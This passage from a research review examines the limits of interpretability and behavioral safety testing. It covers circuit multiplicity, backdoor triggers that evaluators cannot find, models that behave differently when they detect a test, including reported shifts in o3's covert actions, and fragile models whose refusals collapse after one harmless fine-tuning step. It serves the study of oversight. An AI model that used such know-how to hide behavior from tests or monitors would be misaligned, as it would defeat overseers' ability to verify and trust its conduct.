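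ProxPulse can defeat this check because it changes the photographs as well. In one of the two AlexNet layers tested, however, the units ended up ranking ordinary photographs very differently from before, so the new pictures there may partly reflect a real change in what the units detect. When Bareeva and colleagues tried ProxPulse on the wolf spider unit, it lowered the network's accuracy to 69% or less and did not produce a picture close to the Dalmatian.

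Another approach is to make more natural pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images, rather than searching for the highest activation. CLIP recognized the intended class in 67% of VITAL's pictures for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO, a recent method that maximizes activation. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand.

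These comparisons used standard pretrained networks. VITAL might resist the circuit that Geirhos and colleagues added to the last layer, because its search for a class picture doesn't use the class unit's activation. But the reference images for a class unit are chosen by class label, so the picture might show feathers even if the unit detected something else. For units in earlier layers, the references are the image patches that activate the unit most, and an attack like ProxPulse could change which patches those are.

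Other methods use image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the generator Stable Diffusion produce images that strongly activate chosen neurons. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) generates realistic images for network units or brain regions without a separate search for each image. Realistic images should be harder for a hidden classifier to distinguish from photographs, though a developer who knew which generator the auditor would use could train the classifier on its output. Görgün and colleagues also warn that using a generator makes it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

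Researchers appear to have tested only one of these recent proposals, the comparison with top-ranked photographs, on deliberately altered networks. More natural-looking pictures are weak evidence that a method resists tampering. MACO was also meant to improve on older methods, but when Bareeva and colleagues applied it to an altered network's "broccoli" unit, it produced pictures that resembled sea lions.

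## Does one behavior imply one mechanism?

People built most of the pairs so far to fool an oversight tool. Ordinary training can also produce networks that behave alike but work differently inside, and several incompatible explanations can fit even a single network.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns the pixel's color. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input it is meant to receive. Each hidden neuron's activations across the pixels can also be displayed as a picture, so a reader can follow how the network builds the skull layer by layer.

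The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm varied the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The site set no target. For the second network, the researchers arranged the same architecture in layers and started from random weights. They then used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the color of every pixel in the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

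In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures are symmetric from early on, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures form an irregular patchwork, and left-right symmetry appears only in the output layer. The researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the evolved network altered how wide the mouth opened or made one eye wink, and the result still looked like a skull. Changing any weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Two other Picbreeder images showed the same difference between evolved and trained networks.

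Kumar and colleagues call the pattern in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity, such as the matching halves of a face, in several separate pieces, and "entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect each other.

Rotating a layer's activations can make a tidy representation look messy, so the patchwork might only reflect the choice of axes. To check this, the researchers displayed each layer along the directions in which its activations vary most, and also shifted all the weights together in random directions. The contrast between the networks remained in both tests.

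Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, and that this could limit how well they generalize, create and learn. Part of their evidence is that models make inconsistent mistakes. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Such mistakes are weak evidence about mechanisms, because a model with a single procedure for addition could still misread some of the questions. GPT-4 gets both sums right, but the researchers concede that it could be using one procedure or just covering more cases. They also cite more relevant evidence from studies of models' internals. In one, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules for particular positions instead of the general rules.

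The skull is good evidence that identical behavior can come from very different internals, and that the difference matters once someone changes the weights. It is weak evidence of how common such differences are in language models. Representing symmetry doesn't help a network that has to draw only one skull, but it might help one trained on many. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls but did not test it. Gradient descent is not necessarily the cause of the difference, because in an older study the evolutionary algorithm also produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a Picbreeder image as a fixed target.

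### Counting the explanations of one network

A language model does too much to show in one diagram, so researchers look for the circuit behind a particular task. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and the blocks of neurons between attention layers, and whose connections carry one node's output to another. To test a circuit, they switch off every connection outside it, either by setting the signals to zero or by replacing them with signals from a different input, and check whether the model can still do the task.

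One commonly studied task is indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom were in the park, and Tom threw the ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers often speak of "the circuit" for this task, which assumes that the evidence allows only one explanation, a property called identifiability.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. Their main example is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One algorithm computes "a or b" and "not both", then checks that both are true. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then checks that either is true. The two algorithms produce the same outputs but different intermediate values, so it is reasonable to ask which one a network uses.

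The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that made no mistakes. For each of these, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates while staying consistent with their activations. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms, but both fit the network, and 159 matches passed every test.

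Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

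These numbers overstate how much the explanations disagree, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a circuit yields another circuit, and the same algorithm in different neurons counts as another explanation. But preferring simpler circuits still left more than one, and the two XOR algorithms are different. The circuit test also has the weakness seen earlier in the network with two copies of its input. A circuit that passes can compute XOR by itself, but the full network may not rely on it.

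### Do different circuits do different work?

Language models also contain many working circuits for one task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with the rest of the model set to zero. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and they could exclude any one of those connections and still find other good circuits.

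With only the first circuit removed, the model was right 46% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit stops working when the rest of the model is active. The search can switch more than 32,000 connections on or off to get the task right, so it may sometimes build a new solution from the model's parts instead of finding the one the model uses.

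Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether different circuits implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a word-copying task. The models saw five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and then had to produce the target. The researchers ran five versions of the task, one for each of four word-frequency bands and one with a mixture, and extracted three circuits per model for each version, 75 in all.

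The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rarer words were larger, but this may not mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Connections found for only one band also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeating the extraction with new words from the same band produced a different circuit. The researchers call this pattern phantom specialization.

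To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, the two rules demonstrably relied on different components, and the same tests detected this. The tests could still have missed accuracy differences below about 1 to 3 percentage points and specialization within a single component.

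Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports that circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small are not interchangeable. Mahale varied the analyst's choices, such as the search method, the way of switching off connections and the score for judging a circuit, taking every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits had 4% of their connections in common. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the sentences, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

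Much of the disagreement comes from which circuits were compared. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and chose a setting for each model that balanced keeping the circuit small against staying close to the full model's output. Many of Mahale's circuits could barely do the task. Their average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and a third of them had only ten connections. More than half qualified under a score called comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does. A circuit can score well on this measure without being able to do the task by itself.

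Circuits that do no better than guessing will disagree at random, which reveals little about the model's mechanisms. At the sizes with the highest accuracy, pairs of circuits agreed on up to 92% of sentences, but kappa was still below 0.05, so their few mistakes fell mostly on different sentences. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Carefully extracted circuits may therefore differ mainly in ways that don't matter, and an analyst who picks any published settings may still often get a circuit that doesn't work.

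*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines individual neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. All three correctly answer "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a simpler question, who the main character is, the models preferred "Simba". Similar replacements changed the preferred answer on 10 of 11 questions in both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and on 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never changed it.

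Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. However, Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

This pattern may arise because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the correct answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 4.5, any five neurons can reverse it, so two groups with no neurons in common can each do so. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the neurons look hard to replace only when the lead is larger.

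Yavuz also shows how a group of neurons can look more meaningful than it is. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The model needed some signal from these neurons, but apparently not one specific to the city.

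### Comparing networks without explaining them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares two networks directly, without explaining them first. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Its algorithm creates variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. The comparison allows for linear transformations, so a rotation or rescaling doesn't count as a difference.

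Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side. If a network's own variant is closer in s comparisons over n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

When the networks share a mechanism, each network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. When a network's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

To test the algorithm on networks with known mechanisms, the researchers wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two count to detect duplicates. The researchers wrote the procedures in RASP, a programming language for transformers, and turned each one into a hard-coded network. They then produced 100 variants of each network with different architectures and weights but the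 same procedure. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high, pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged only 0.01.

On indirect object identification, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, models in one family also tend to share training data, which could itself make their activations similar. The algorithm also needs to know which components lie outside the circuit. For these models the researchers relied on published circuits, so any doubts about those circuits also apply to the scores.

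*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weights. Because ReLU networks are hard to compare exactly, the paper uses networks that multiply values together, so their outputs are polynomials in their inputs. For example, one network might compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and another x₁·x₁ − x₂·x₂. Their weights differ, but both outputs equal x₁² − x₂².

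Their measure, tensor similarity, compares the polynomials much as one compares the directions of two vectors. It equals 1 if and only if one network's output is the same positive multiple of the other's on every input. A deep network's full polynomial would be too large to write down, but the similarity can be computed layer by layer without it.

In one test, the researchers trained a network to read digits in photographs of house numbers. They then added a backdoor by continuing the training with a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labeling those images 9. The network then read 96% of marked images as a 9 and still read 81% of ordinary test images correctly. The researchers compared versions of the network saved before and after they added the backdoor. For each measure, they subtracted the average similarity between the two periods from the average similarity within them, so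 a higher number means a clearer separation. Outputs on ordinary images gave 0.09, tensor similarity gave 0.24, and tensor similarity for the digit 9 alone gave 0.43. Outputs on marked images gave 0.62, but an evaluator would have to know the trigger to use them.

Tensor similarity is meant to compare mechanisms, but it detects only differences in function. It gives exact twins a score of 1 however they compute their answers, so it satisfies implementation invariance. Its advantage is that it can expose an on-data twin without anyone having to guess which input would reveal the difference. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the measure doesn't work on most current architectures, and their largest example is a two-layer language model.

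### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

An auditor who can't see inside a closed model might study an open model that gives similar answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models in *Surrogate Fidelity*. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the researchers recorded how strongly each model favored one answer. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how that preference changed. For each pair of models they computed a squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers perfectly predict the other's. The median across pairs was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences.

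Much of the agreement between models on answers arises because both lean toward yes when the correct answer is yes and toward no when it is no, so it doesn't show that they agree on answers more than on the evidence for them. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, median agreement was 0.50 on answers and 0.43 on the effects of deleting text, and among the others it was 0.41 and 0.43. When both models were right, they agreed more about the effects of deletions than about how strongly to favor the answer. The size of the deleted text also matters, since median agreement on deletions fell to 0.17 when the researchers deleted single words.

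Similar internals didn't guarantee similar use of the evidence either. Average attention to each part of the prompt was similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. But an open model's attention predicted almost nothing about how deletions affected other models, with a median squared correlation of 0.002.

An open model can still be a useful stand-in for a closed one on some questions. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for picking the sentence by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a stand-in on the same kind of claim an auditor wants to make. Deleting sentences can support a claim about which evidence a closed model uses,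 but not about which circuit processes it.

### When is one good explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to these findings, which is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for instance, describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions.

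This reply works when an overseer can check the result directly. If changing a few neurons stops a model from giving an unwanted answer, and the fix holds up in testing, it doesn't matter that changing other neurons would have worked too. Any explanation that correctly predicts a model's answers on ordinary inputs is useful for predicting its answers on more of them. If two explanations predict different answers on an unusual input, an evaluator can often run that input and see which is right.

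The reply fails when an overseer needs to know about everything the model could do. Disabling one circuit may not remove a dangerous ability, because another circuit may take over. Researchers have found backup attention heads in GPT-2 that become active when the main heads for indirect object identification are disabled. Similarly, an auditor can't rule out a backdoor by finding a circuit that accounts for the model's ordinary answers, because the backdoor may be outside that circuit. The reply also helps little if someone will train the model further, as the two skull networks illustrate.

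Uniqueness matters for official records as well, because two competent auditors should reach compatible conclusions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale converted each GPT-2 circuit into a short statement about which layers handle the task and how widely it is spread across components. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that many components handle the task, mostly in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that a few components handle it, mostly in late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73% of the time. They still differed 27% of the time when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement.

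Mahale proposes accepting such a statement as evidence only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it. Agreement fell far short of even the most lenient threshold considered, 80%. Agreement alone isn't enough either, because all the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random sets of connections of that size. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This would make an auditor's account more stable, but a second auditor using a different search method might still reach a different account.

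## What can behavioral tests alone establish?

The simplest behavioral test is to run a model on random inputs and count the bad answers. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000. The probability that 10,000 independent random inputs all miss the problem is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior, an evaluator needs about 30,000 inputs. If the probability of misbehavior is p, the number needed is roughly ln(20)/p, or about 3/p.

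By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who runs n random tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 30,000 tests, that is one in 10,000, so a model that holds 10 million conversations a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), people may encounter even a one-in-a-million behavior thousands of times a day.

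Random testing works for any model, regardless of how it computes its answers. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) analyzes how many samples an evaluator needs to estimate a model's average performance on known distributions of inputs, such as the questions of different groups of users. If the distributions don't overlap, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of distributions. If they overlap enough, the evaluator can use one set of samples for all of them, and the number of samples grows only logarithmically.

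Establishing that a model always follows a rule is much harder. Suppose a model correctly adds any two numbers of up to ten digits, except for one pair. There are 10²⁰ pairs, so a billion random tests would have a one in 100 billion chance of finding the error. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. For circuits that read n bits, reliably telling a perfect circuit from one that errs on M inputs takes on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries, where M depends on the size of the circuits. The number of queries can far exceed the number of bits in a full description of the circuit, so a few errors can go undetected even in a simple model.

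### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule holds only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in real use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how wrong an evaluator can be when the two differ. One example of such a difference is a self-driving car tested mostly without snow but driven where it snows often.

In Srivastava's set-up, a model behaves differently when a trigger, such as snow, is present. The trigger occurs with probability at most ε in the tests and at least δ in real use. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss with the trigger and without it. The evaluator sees only the model's outputs and tries to estimate its average loss in real use.

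Now compare a safe model with an unsafe one that differs only on inputs with the trigger. Their average losses in real use differ by at least δL. If an evaluator draws m random test inputs, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, and the results are then the same for both models. Whatever loss the evaluator reports, it must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava's proof uses a slightly looser step, and concludes that the expected error for at least one of the models is no smaller than

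(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in half of all real inputs, and raises the loss from 0 to 1. The bound is about 0.11 after 1,000 tests and about 0.006 after 30,000.

An evaluator who thought of snow could simply test the car in snow. Srivastava's second bound therefore covers adaptive evaluators, who can choose any input and base each choice on earlier answers. To make this hard, the construction scatters the trigger over the inputs with a hash function, which works like a random lottery. Each input contains the trigger with probability ε, and earlier answers give no clue about where to look next. The chance of finding the trigger in m queries is at most mε, and the worst-case expected error is at least

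(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε and L and 1,000 queries, the bound is only about 0.00002, because a scattered trigger is as rare in real use as it is in tests. The abstract on the paper's listing page gives a much larger adaptive bound, δL/16, but the proof in Srivastava's text supports only the bound with ε.

A trigger can be common in real use and still almost impossible to find only if someone puts it into the real inputs. Srivastava's third result describes how to do this with a function that anyone who has it can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. Each input has a message and a code, and the model misbehaves when the function turns the code into the message. Whoever holds the key can attach the right code to every real message, which makes δ equal to 1, while an evaluator has practically no chance of guessing a valid pair.

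This barrier disappears if the evaluator can compute the function, because they could then pick any code, compute the matching message and trigger the behavior. The barrier also rests on standard but unproven assumptions, as cryptographic backdoors do. It requires a malicious operator, so it has little bearing on accidents like the car in snow.

Srivastava then considers an evaluator with internal access, who has a probe that detects whether the trigger is active. Suppose the probe flags 90% of inputs with the trigger and 10% of the others. If it flags 26% of real inputs, the trigger is active in (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%, of them. This method works with any probe that is better than chance and has known error rates, however rare the trigger was in the tests.

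But the evaluator also needs a random sample of real inputs, and anyone with such a sample could run the model on it and average the losses without a probe. With this probe, Srivastava's formula requires about 62,000 real inputs and the same number of test inputs to estimate the loss within 0.05 with 95% confidence, while averaging requires about 740 real inputs. The earlier limits don't apply to the theorem because it assumes access to real inputs, and it doesn't establish that internal access is enough without them.

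All of these are worst-case results. Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

### What a pass rules out

A passed test rules out every model that would have failed it. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks which models remain. The main theorem assumes that the evaluator observes a finite set of interactions, that models can react to signs of testing, and that two models exist that agree on all the tested interactions but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test limited to those interactions can tell the two models apart.

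The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so the theorem is mainly useful for stating exactly what a pass means. A pass places the model in a class of on-data twins, which all behave the same way in the test. More tests can shrink this class, but no finite number of tests will narrow it to one model if the possible models are varied enough.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky agent 0.008%. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky agent 48.381%.

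The second agent can behave differently only because it can tell from the guardrails whether it is in a test. Santos-Grueiro shows that the rate of any behavior can differ between testing and real use by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between what a model observes and whether it is being tested. I is zero if the observations reveal nothing about whether the model is being tested, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they reveal it completely. Realistic tests can lower I, but it has to be tiny to guarantee similar behavior. A value of 0.005, less than 1% of the maximum, still allows a difference of 10 percentage points. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, a forum post, likewise argues that black-box alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model can't reliably distinguish them from deployment.

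To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro finetuned Llama-3.2-3B to print "refuse" when the prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. On new questions, it always printed the right label if the announcement used the original wording. When the announcement was reworded, it printed the right label in only 16% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of them. It had apparently learned particular phrases rather than the difference between a test and real use, so an evaluator could have exposed it by rewording the prompt.

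The experiment is therefore only an example of a model whose behavior in a fixed test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro claims no more than that, and says that compliance doesn't imply deception and that behavioral tests remain indispensable.

### After the next update

Even if an evaluator could test every possible input, the results would describe only the current version of a model. Developers and customers keep training models, and two models that behave identically on every input can respond very differently to the same training.

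In the earlier example, one training step on the input (3, 2) lowered the original network's output from 5 to 4.87 and its rescaled twin's from 5 to about −4.00. The target was 4, the loss was ½(output − 4)², and the step size was 0.01. The step changed only the output weights, from (1, 1) to (0.97, 0.98) in the original and from (0.1, 10) to (−0.2, 9.998) in the twin.

The step also changes the outputs for other inputs. Both networks returned 1 for (1, 0) before the step, but the original now returns 0.97 and the twin returns −2. The choice of scaling factor determines how far the twin's outputs move. With a factor of 20 instead of 10, its output for (3, 2) would have fallen to about −31.

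Bakman and colleagues prove a much more general result. Under mild conditions, for any well-behaved network, any set of update data and any forbidden output, there is a second network that gives the same outputs as the first until it is updated, then gives the forbidden output after a single gradient step on that data. The data can be entirely harmless and unrelated to the forbidden output. Because the two networks give identical outputs before the update, even unlimited querying at that stage can't show which one an evaluator has.

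The proof approximates the network with a simpler one, splits its last layer in two, and then picks a matrix A that leaves the outputs unchanged but steers the update, as the scaling factors did in the example. This works only if the update changes just the split layer and the network makes some error on the update data, since otherwise the step would change nothing. Because A depends on the data and the step size, the theorem shows that for any given update some twin misbehaves, not that one network misbehaves after every update. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs a twin can hide may grow in proportion to its number of hidden neurons.

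Bakman and colleagues also produced fragile versions of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, that do well on standard tests but misbehave after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples. They tested whether the models refused harmful requests, answered trivia questions honestly, and withheld facts about fictional authors that they were supposed to have forgotten. They built the fragile versions with one set of examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and then tried updates with examples from Dolly, a similar collection, and with math problems. The table gives the results for the fragile versions.

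| Test | Model | Before update | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | Llama | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| | Mistral | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |
| Correct trivia answers | Llama | 54.9% | 6.2% | 52.6% | 54.9% |
| | Mistral | 61.4% | 12.6% | 18.5% | 52.8% |
| Score on "forgotten" facts | Llama | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Mistral | 0% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% |

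The same updates changed the original Llama's results on these tests by less than 2 percentage points and the original Mistral's by less than 7. The fragile versions changed far more, but how much depended on the update. Other Alpaca examples also triggered the effect and Dolly partly did, but math problems mostly did not. The step size also mattered. When Bakman and colleagues tried to build models that would react to a step ten times smaller, the models either did badly before the update or hardly changed after it.

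According to the paper's abstract, the capacity to hide misbehavior increases with model scale, but the experiment behind this claim used only the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It varied the rank of the model's LoRA adapters from 2 to 16, which changes how many weights can be trained. The number of random sequences the model could hide until an update grew roughly in line with the rank. This fits the second theorem but doesn't show whether a larger model would hide more.

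These language models also don't behave exactly like the originals. Before the update, the original Mistral gave safe replies to 85.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 94.8% for the fragile version. Bakman and colleagues concede that sufficiently thorough testing might tell such models apart, but they reply that a developer could make a fragile model behave well on any fixed benchmark. This is a good reason not to rely on public benchmarks, but a developer can't prepare a model in the same way for questions an evaluator keeps secret.

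Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such fragile models arise in ordinary training. They think milder forms may occur naturally, such as misbehavior that appears only after many harmless updates. Their results matter most when an evaluator can't trust the developer, or when someone wants to treat one round of testing as permanently valid. The obvious remedy is to retest the model after every update.

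### Searching for failures

The worst-case results concern failures that give no warning. Many real failures leave hints, and an evaluator who follows them can do much better than random sampling.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* proposes a way to estimate how often a model gives a rare kind of reply to a fixed prompt. As the model writes, the method shifts more of the sampling to the partial replies that look most informative. This can help with very rare replies. Suppose, for example, that unsafe replies develop in three stages, where one reply in 100 reaches the first stage and one in 100 of those at each stage reaches the next. An evaluator can make many copies of the replies that reach the first stage, let the model continue them, and do the same at the second stage. A few thousand samples per stage are enough to estimate each rate, and multiplying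 the three rates gives the overall rate, one in a million.

Another approach, importance sampling, makes the bad behavior more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. For example, an evaluator might alter a model's activations so that the model gives an unsafe reply once in 100 times instead of once in a million. Each unsafe reply then counts for less in the estimate, according to how much more likely the alteration made it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes work of this kind that needed far fewer samples than random testing. The paper's own method also searches a model's activations, partly because text is hard to vary in small steps. Both methods measure behavior but need access to the model's internals.

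The paper also warns that finding one failure doesn't establish how likely that failure is. A single unsafe reply refutes the claim that a model never gives one. But someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know whether the failure will happen once a year or a thousand times a day.

These methods rely on measuring how close a partial reply or an altered activation is to the failure. They may work well for a model that slides gradually into unsafe advice, but would be little help with a trigger like Srivastava's secret code, because an almost correct code produces the same harmless answer as any other wrong one.

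### What kind of evidence would persuade people?

A correct finding about a model's internals has limited use if nobody acts on it. In a 2025 forum post, *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade decision-makers to do something costly, such as withdrawing a model. For example, a probe for deception might fire more often when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape. Even if very strong theory and experiments support the probe, Greenblatt expects this result to convince few people unless the model also does something bad that they can understand.

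Greenblatt still sees several uses for internal tools. They could lead researchers to an input on which the model does something obviously bad, or support one interpretation of bad behavior over another. Developers could also use them to improve their safeguards, or agree in advance to take certain steps if a tool raises an alarm. But researchers have to show restraint when searching for damning inputs, because with enough effort someone might make any model look bad.

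One commenter on the post objected that it offers little evidence about how decision-makers behave, and suggested looking at past responses to risks such as tobacco and ozone-damaging chemicals. Another compared internal tools to recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which doctors sometimes act on before a patient has symptoms because studies have linked certain patterns to later illness. People could come to trust a probe in the same way if its alarms repeatedly matched misbehavior they could see for themselves. Greenblatt accepts that this would make internal evidence more convincing, but doubts that it would help much unless it happened many times in models that people actually use.

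Whether evidence persuades people is also separate from whether it is correct. An engineer who trusts a probe can act on its warning even if the company's board would not.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues for internal access to models in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). It argues that black-box results are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognize tests. Several recent models have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

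This is strong evidence that a belief about being tested can change what a model does. The evidence is behavioral, because the researchers measured what the model did after they edited its reasoning, and neither step requires looking at weights or activations. The model's next words depend on the text so far, including its reasoning, so the edit amounts to a query that outside users normally can't send, and exact twins would respond to it identically.

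Other examples depend on internals. Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that turns activations into text, and found signs of awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time. The model's written output showed such signs 0.8% of the time. If the internal tools are accurate, this suggests that reading the model's reasoning misses most cases, but their accuracy is hard to check when the model writes nothing about being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested that it had found in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, some kinds of misbehavior became more common. That result is easier to interpret because the misbehavior is visible.

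Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' unedited reasoning, activations, and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to finetune the models. It also wants companies that suppress models' awareness of testing in their own evaluations to let outsiders do the same. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome. Most of these requests are compatible with Greenblatt's argument, because evaluators could use the extra access to find or produce behavior that anyone can judge.

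An evaluator with finetuning access could also update a copy of the model and repeat the behavioral tests to check for the kind of fragility that Bakman and colleagues demonstrated. The check would cover only the updates that the evaluator tried. An evaluator who finetuned only on math problems would have found little wrong with most of the fragile models.

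## What do the proofs of undetectable backdoors establish?

Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of network can contain a backdoor that no examiner could find in a reasonable amount of time, either by testing the model's behavior or by inspecting its weights. Each proof covers only certain models and makes its own assumptions, and these determine what an overseer can conclude from it.

### The examiner's game

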